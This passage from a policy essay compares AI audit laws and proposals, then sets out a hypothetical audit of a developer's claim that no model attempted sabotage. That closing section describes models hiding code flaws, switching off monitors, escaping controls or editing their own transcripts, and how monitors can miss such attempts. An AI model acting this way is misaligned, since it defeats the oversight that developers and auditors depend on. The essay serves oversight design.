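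A company might cut a paragraph explaining how its filter recognises questions about biological weapons and replace it with a note that it has removed technical details of a safeguard for public safety. Readers would know roughly what they were missing, but no outsider would have checked whether the reason was genuine. California's attorney general could investigate later, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

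SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A large developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far they were involved. The law also protects staff responsible for assessing such risks who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't mention reports to outside auditors, so it would not clearly protect an engineer who took the same concern to an auditor such as METR.

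However, SB 53 does cover internal models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state has to rely on this summary because the law gives officials no power to test the models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require audits either. Earlier drafts of both laws required annual outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement. The RAISE Act does create an office to oversee AI developers. It will be part of the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that fined Goldman Sachs over the leaked documents. The department has experience examining banks but will have to learn what to look for in an AI company.

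Illinois has gone further and requires an audit. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects the new auditors to work like accounting firms, checking safety procedures and legal compliance. The requirement could help such a profession grow, but the first audits may be poor.

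| | Outside audit | Special power to inspect models | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Expected of most signatories' riskiest models under the Code | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| SB 53 (California) | Not required | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Not required | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Promised | No | None |

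### Do legal powers solve the access problem?

Legal powers do solve the problem of companies refusing access. Anthropic could drop METR's check on how it divided its computing power, but if the Commission needed the same figures to judge whether a company was complying with the Act, the company would have to supply them or risk a fine. The Commission also doesn't have to worry about losing future access if its report is harsh.

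Officials with broad inspection powers still need the expertise to know what to ask for. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and companies can outbid governments for the people who understand both. The US government has a body for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the June order gave it no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but they would probably come from the small group of organisations that already work for the companies. The EU would then have legal authority over the companies but not a fully separate set of auditors.

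Legal powers can also make a theft more damaging, because a regulator that collects secrets from several rivals becomes a better target than any one of them. Intruders have broken into the OCC and the European Medicines Agency, an EU body. The July regulation requires companies to send documents to the Commission electronically, including any source code they submit in their defence. The Commission could still inspect weights on the company's own systems, as American examiners now can with a bank's most sensitive files, because the regulation does not require the company to hand over a copy.

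Legal penalties for leaks are more useful against a regulator's staff than against intruders. The US Trade Secrets Act would cover federal employees who tested a model under the June order. It would generally not cover the private auditors companies hire under the Accord. Those auditors are bound mainly by their contracts.

Statutes last longer than promises or executive orders, but how much longer depends on politics. On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the Commission kept its power to evaluate models.

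Political pressure can also affect how an agency uses the powers it keeps. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes three camps in the Trump administration. One put innovation first, another wanted tighter limits on frontier models because it feared foreign adversaries would use them as weapons, and a third favoured voluntary early access. The order reflects the third camp's view, and a change of personnel could produce a different order. The European Commission, which would fine an American AI company, also negotiates trade with the American government, which has repeatedly attacked the EU's digital rules. Bank examiners face pressure too, but they routinely examine thousands of banks, so a single inspection rarely becomes a diplomatic incident.

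Secrecy makes such pressure hard to detect. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, which it had discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. The government has good reason to hide individual test questions, but not who runs the tests or what happens when a model fails. If those details are secret too, the public can't tell whether officials treated a politically favoured company like any other.

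## Which design features carry over to AI

Statistical offices, bank examiners, drug regulators and courts all protect secrets with rules that suit their own circumstances. Some of those rules would work just as well at an AI company. Others depend on something AI lacks, such as a large number of firms or a regulator that can block sales. Feature by feature, the arrangements compare like this:

| Feature | Data enclaves | Bank examination | Drug review | Court inspection | METR at Anthropic | Carries over to AI? |
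|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Agency approves projects | Statute | No approval, no sales | Court order | Invitation | Bank version, with changes |
| Penalty for a leak | Up to 5 years in prison | Up to 1 year for borrowers' details | Up to 1 year | Contempt of court | Contract | With changes |
| Place of work | Agency's lab or remote desktop | Bank and agency | Mostly the agency | Company's inspection room | Anthropic's workspace and devices | As it is |
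| Check on what leaves | Agency checks results | Secrecy rules follow each document | Agency edits before publishing | Company checks excerpts | Anthropic reviews reports | With changes |
| Last word on redactions | Agency | Agency, then courts | Agency, then courts | Judge | Anthropic | EU version, with changes |
| What becomes public | Research results | Very little | Reviews of approved drugs | Redacted filings | Findings, and whether Anthropic cut anything | Drug version with changes, bank version no |
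| Conflicts and later jobs | No commercial use of data | One-year wait for senior examiners | No drug shares, no wait | Screening of experts | No shares | Share ban as it is, waits with changes |
| Protection after disclosure | Census reports barred from lawsuits | Legal privilege survives | Years of data exclusivity | Return or destroy | Mainly contract | Privilege with a new law, exclusivity no |

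### The right to enter

Auditing by invitation works only while the company wants to be audited. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

The FDA's power to block sales doesn't suit AI. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone buys it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and a ban on sales doesn't constrain a developer with nothing to sell. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as a company that doesn't prioritize releasing products.

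Bank examination fits AI better, because examiners inspect a business that is already running, including the parts its customers never see. The EU's AI Act adopts much of this approach, but it may not cover models that a company uses only internally, and it doesn't mention interviews with staff. A law modelled on bank examination would have to cover both.

Where no such law exists, auditors can borrow a practice from accounting. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. This pressures the company only if the auditor can publish the refusal, as Transluce has the right to do at OpenAI.

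### Penalties for leaks

The threat of prison deters people only if someone can detect a leak and prove who caused it. This is often possible with weights, because moving a terabyte takes time and leaves traces in the company's logs, and people may recognise a stolen model when it turns up online. It is rarely possible with know-how, because if a rival adopts the same training method a few months after an audit, its researchers may have thought of it themselves.

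Criminal penalties carry over well for bulk copying, and US law already makes deliberate theft of trade secrets a crime. For careless talk, the Census Bureau's escalating bans are a better model. Only a handful of companies need AI auditors, so losing access could end an auditor's career. To enforce the bans, someone would have to keep a register of approved auditors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend.

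Penalties can also scare away honest auditors. The protective order in the authors' cases against OpenAI made no exception for warning a regulator about a danger, and a law on AI audits would need one. Auditors have far less money than developers, so the fear of a lawsuit could keep them away from the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

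### Where auditors work

Punishment can't undo a leak of weights, because anyone with a copy can make more. So auditors should inspect the weights where they are held instead of receiving a copy. Enclaves, inspection rooms and the bank agencies' new rules for highly sensitive files all work this way, and the approach carries over to AI unchanged. It may work even better for AI than for statistics, because nobody can memorise a trillion weights the way an economist can memorise a firm's sales figure.

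The Census Bureau has no stake in what economists find in the enclave it runs, but an AI company would be running the machines that outsiders use to look for its mistakes. The newspapers suing OpenAI lost part of their work on a machine that OpenAI ran. Auditors need a backup of their own files that the company can't open or erase.

Even with separate rooms, people can leave with know-how in their heads. Brundage and colleagues point to "clean teams", which companies use when they negotiate a merger. A small group reads the other side's sensitive files and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An auditor with several clients could similarly keep people who have seen one developer's training methods off work for its rivals for a time. Under this rule, a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would quickly run out of available staff.

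Enclaves also take too long to admit researchers. A census researcher waits six or seven months to start. Major AI model releases are roughly 110 days apart, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so one or two could pass before an auditor started work. The British system solves most of this problem by accrediting researchers before they have a project. AI auditors could also pass their checks in advance and then start within days.

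### What may leave

A statistical office can publish totals without revealing any one firm's figure because most totals cover many firms. Only three or four companies lead in AI, so each could subtract its own figure from a total and narrow down its rivals' figures.

Suppose three developers use 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power for training, and an auditor publishes only the total, 100. The second developer subtracts its own 30 and learns that the other two used 70 between them. If it can tell from the size of the smallest developer's data centers that its figure is between 18 and 22, then the largest used

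70 − 22 = 48 to 70 − 18 = 52 units,

which is within 4 percent of the truth. The p-percent rule with *p* at 10 would have allowed this total, because the smallest developer's 20 units are well above a tenth of the largest developer's 50. The rule doesn't allow for what rivals already know about one another. A rule that every total must cover at least ten firms would block all such totals.

Publishing only industry totals therefore won't work as a way to hide an AI company's figures. Auditors will usually have to report on one named company at a time and protect its figures by answering narrow questions. For example, reporting that a company used at least the promised share of its computing power for safety reveals much less than reporting the share itself.

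Egress review, the check on what information can leave, carries over to AI if the reviewer works for neither the company nor the auditor. In the Gemini pilot, both sides agreed beforehand on what could leave. For reports written by people, someone has to read the text. The Census Bureau tells researchers to allow six weeks for this review. An auditor who has found an unfixed security hole can't wait that long, so the reviewer should have a deadline of a few days.

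### Who decides on redactions

In Europe, drug companies propose redactions and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decides. The European Commission has similar powers over AI companies. This works because the decision-maker has no commercial stake and a court can correct its mistakes.

Nobody holds that position in American AI audits. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a British parliamentary committee then asked about the basis for the cuts. In a letter dated December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. By comparison, FDA staff may show a drug company's trade secrets to Congress.

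The committee could have read the report at Anthropic's office without taking a copy, as bank examiners sometimes do. Members could still have leaked what they remembered, but the risk to Anthropic would have been much smaller than if it had sent the document to Parliament.

The European rule carries over to published reports on AI audits if the two sides name a neutral arbiter before the audit starts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend arbitration. The arbiter should consider what readers lose as well as what the company risks. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so readers of the November report lost the chance to disagree with METR's interpretation.

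Anthropic could reply that wrongly releasing a training method does permanent damage, whereas a decision to withhold it can be changed later. This is a good reason to give the company a week to go to court before publication, as the Commission does, but not to give it the final say. Staffing is a harder problem, because shortages hampered the EMA's policy and an AI arbiter would also need technical experts who don't depend on the developers.

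### What the public should learn

Regulators keep bank examinations secret partly because bad news can cause a run, but AI companies have no depositors. Customers may leave and investors may sell after a bad audit, but losing users doesn't make a model more dangerous. The main argument for permanent secrecy therefore doesn't carry over to AI.

Two narrower arguments for confidentiality do carry over to AI. Staff may speak more openly if their words stay private, which is a reason to protect interview notes. A report that describes a broken safeguard could also help attackers, but only until the company repairs the safeguard, so delaying publication by some weeks is enough.

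The drug model fits better. Like the FDA, an AI auditor could publish its findings, methods and doubts without revealing how the company makes its product. Separating the two is harder for AI than for drugs, because training methods are sometimes the evidence. METR faced this problem in November, but it is much smaller when the auditor is assessing whether a monitor worked.

The auditor should also write the public summary. When drug companies described the FDA's rejection letters in their own press releases, they left out most of the criticism.

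The FDA can publish after approval because the drug then stays the same, but an AI model may change. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because attackers find new ways around its safeguards and developers change its design. They expect findings about access controls and monitoring to last longer, and findings about who can stop a release to last longest. AI audits therefore need the rule Brundage and colleagues propose, that each conclusion list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially.

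### Shares and later jobs

The FDA's ban on owning shares in the companies it regulates carries over unchanged, at least for the people who lead an audit. Many AI experts hold shares in private developers and can't easily sell them. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts help with an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead one.

Waiting periods need more change. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, so that they don't go easy on a future employer. But an AI auditor can do more damage by joining the audited company's rival, which the bank rule allows. A rule for AI would have to cover moves to the audited company and to its rivals.

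A long ban of this kind could leave nobody willing to do the work. Bank examiners can choose among thousands of banks for their next job, while AI auditors come from the same small labour market as the developers' own researchers and have few other places to go. But AI secrets lose their value quickly. At one major release every 110 days, a year covers about three releases, so even a six-month ban would protect a good deal, and it would be easier to accept if the auditor's employer paid a salary during the wait. Brundage and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction.

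An auditor with few clients also depends heavily on each one's fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An auditor with four clients paying equal fees would get 25 percent from each.

### Protection after disclosure

Data exclusivity doesn't carry over to AI. It works for drugs because a company's rival needs a regulator's permission to rely on published trial results, but nobody needs permission to train a model. A developer that read about a better training method could start using it the same day, and the method's inventor would struggle to prove where the idea came from.

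The protection that lets banks show privileged material to their supervisors without waiving privilege carries over to AI, but it requires a statute. Until AI companies are covered by one, their lawyers have a good reason to keep private auditors away from records of past incidents.

A statute could also protect an auditor's notes from subpoenas, much as census law protects survey answers. It should cover only the auditor's copies, so that people harmed by a model could still demand the originals from the company, just as a bank's loan files don't become confidential because an examiner has read them.

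### The 2026 frontier AI auditing proposal

Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, now leads AVERI, the institute that supplied the secret prompts for the Gemini pilot. In January 2026, he and colleagues at more than twenty other organisations proposed a system of private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, but that only governments can enforce minimum standards.

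They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit can give:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access, some documents, a few interviews | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across departments | Undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
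| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, any system or decision | Tampered monitoring, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading companies soon. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began quickly. AAL-4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

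Many of these design features come from financial auditing. Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and honest error from fraud. They may not sell certain other services to companies they audit. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors themselves, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also take two warnings from the field: auditors missed or tolerated fraud at Enron and Wirecard before the companies collapsed, and the public still tends to think, wrongly, that a clean audit rules out fraud.

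METR's November study at Anthropic shows that a real audit can span more than one level. Its length, interviews and internal data fit AAL-2. But METR didn't test the models, and Anthropic dropped one topic, so the study was far from AAL-3, which lets an auditor examine anything.

### Objections to the proposal

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies' safety claims because they are too vague to verify. Even a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. This is the most serious objection to the comparison with accounting, but it applies less to claims about past events, such as whether a monitor was running in August, because an auditor can check those against records.

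Auditors at the two lower levels also have little chance of catching a company that sets out to fool them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. The levels that could catch such cheating didn't yet exist when the proposal appeared. Until they do, AAL-2 auditors should state plainly in their reports that they assume the company is honest.

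Payment is another weak point acknowledged in the proposal. An auditor chosen and paid by its client may hope for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. Under the White House Accord, however, each company is to hire its own auditor by December 31.

AVERI has interests of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from audits because insurers need to know how risky a developer is. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former staff of frontier AI companies. These interests are a reason to want people from outside the AI and auditing industries on any oversight board, as the proposal recommends, but they don't make the proposal wrong.

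The levels also describe how much an auditor can learn, but not how well the auditor will keep it secret. An AAL-3 auditor could see everything, and so could leak any of it. The proposal lists many safeguards, from background checks to sealed hardware, but doesn't say which ones each level requires. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds it still unclear how to balance meaningful access against the risk of theft and disclosure. An audit needs a separate plan for secrecy, fitted to the claim the auditor is checking.

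### A worked audit of a sabotage claim

Suppose a company says that no model attempted sabotage during three months of internal use. The company and the auditor first agree that sabotage means a deliberate attempt by a model to damage the company's work or escape its controls, for example by hiding a flaw in code or switching off a monitor. The rest of the plan borrows from several places:

| Question | Answer | Main source of the idea |
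|---|---|---|
| Which records? | Transcripts with raw reasoning, alarms, code changes, system logs, computing records | Bank examination |
| Held where? | On the company's servers | Inspection rooms |
| Read by whom? | Six accredited people with no shares in AI developers | British data enclave, drug review |
| What leaves? | A report and a fixed list of figures | Data enclaves |
| Who rules on redactions? | An arbiter named in advance | EMA |
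| What do readers learn? | Findings, gaps, refusals and cuts | Drug review, METR |

The auditor needs the models' raw reasoning to tell sabotage from a mistake. The auditor also needs logs from systems that the models can't edit, because a model that sabotaged something might also alter its own transcript. The records must cover every model in use, including those the company never plans to release.

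The company could alter the records too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that even white-box access isn't enough if nobody has attested that the material is genuine. So every night the company calculates a hash of that day's records and sends it to the auditor. Ninety 32-byte hashes total 2,880 bytes and reveal almost nothing about the contents. If anyone later changes a transcript, that day's records will no longer match the hash the auditor holds. Because a hash can only expose changes made after it is sent, the audit has to begin before the three-month period it covers.

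Because a hash can't show whether the records were complete in the first place, the auditor compares them with the company's chip use. If internal models used a million chip-hours and the transcripts account for 970,000, the auditor asks the company why 3 percent of the activity is missing from the transcripts.

Suppose the models ran 10 million sessions. If the team reads 3,000 of them at random and finds no sabotage, it can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about

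3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 percent

of sessions contain any, and 0.1 percent of 10 million is 10,000 sessions. Random reading can't settle a claim about rare events, so an AI model has to search all the transcripts.

The searching model should come from a different developer. The company will already have used its own models as monitors, and a model from the same family may have the same blind spots. Suppose the monitor and the searcher each miss 10 percent of attempts. Following *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses. The chance that both miss the same attempt is

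*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This is 1 percent with no correlation and 5.5 percent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) with a correlation of 0.5. An open-weight model from another developer can run on the company's own servers, so no transcript has to leave them.

To test the search, the auditor adds 200 invented sabotage attempts to a copy of the records. If the search catches 190, its catch rate is 95 percent, give or take about 3 points. That rate applies only to attempts that resemble the invented ones, so the search could still miss a trick nobody has imagined.

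The search will also raise false alarms. If it flags one innocent session in a thousand, the team will have 10,000 to check. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,670 hours, or seven weeks for six people. A second, slower search can remove the obvious false alarms first.

The audit team doesn't need to know how the company trains its models, so the company can withhold its training files, which removes a large part of the risk of leaking know-how. Staff may answer any question about sabotage or monitoring unless the answer would reveal something on a short written list of secrets, and the team chooses whom to ask. The team works on company devices and keeps an encrypted backup of its notes with the arbiter.

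If the team finds an attempt, it tells the company immediately and allows up to 30 days for repairs before publishing. The company can propose cuts to the report, with a reason for each, and the arbiter decides within five working days. Some facts are exempt from cuts because both sides agreed at the start to publish them: the share of activity searched, the catch rate, the number of attempts found, the number of sessions nobody could explain, and every request the company refused. None of these would help a rival train a better model. The company's board receives the full report, and regulators and legislators can read it at the company's office.

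This would be roughly an AAL-2 audit on AVERI's scale, plus a computing-power check from the higher levels, and would probably cost more than $1 million. Readers of the public report might learn that the auditor searched 97 percent of internal activity with a method that caught 190 of 200 planted attempts, found no sabotage, and could not explain three sessions. They would also learn that the company had refused one request and the arbiter had allowed two cuts that didn't affect the conclusion. The auditor would not claim that no model attempted sabotage, because no auditor could know that.
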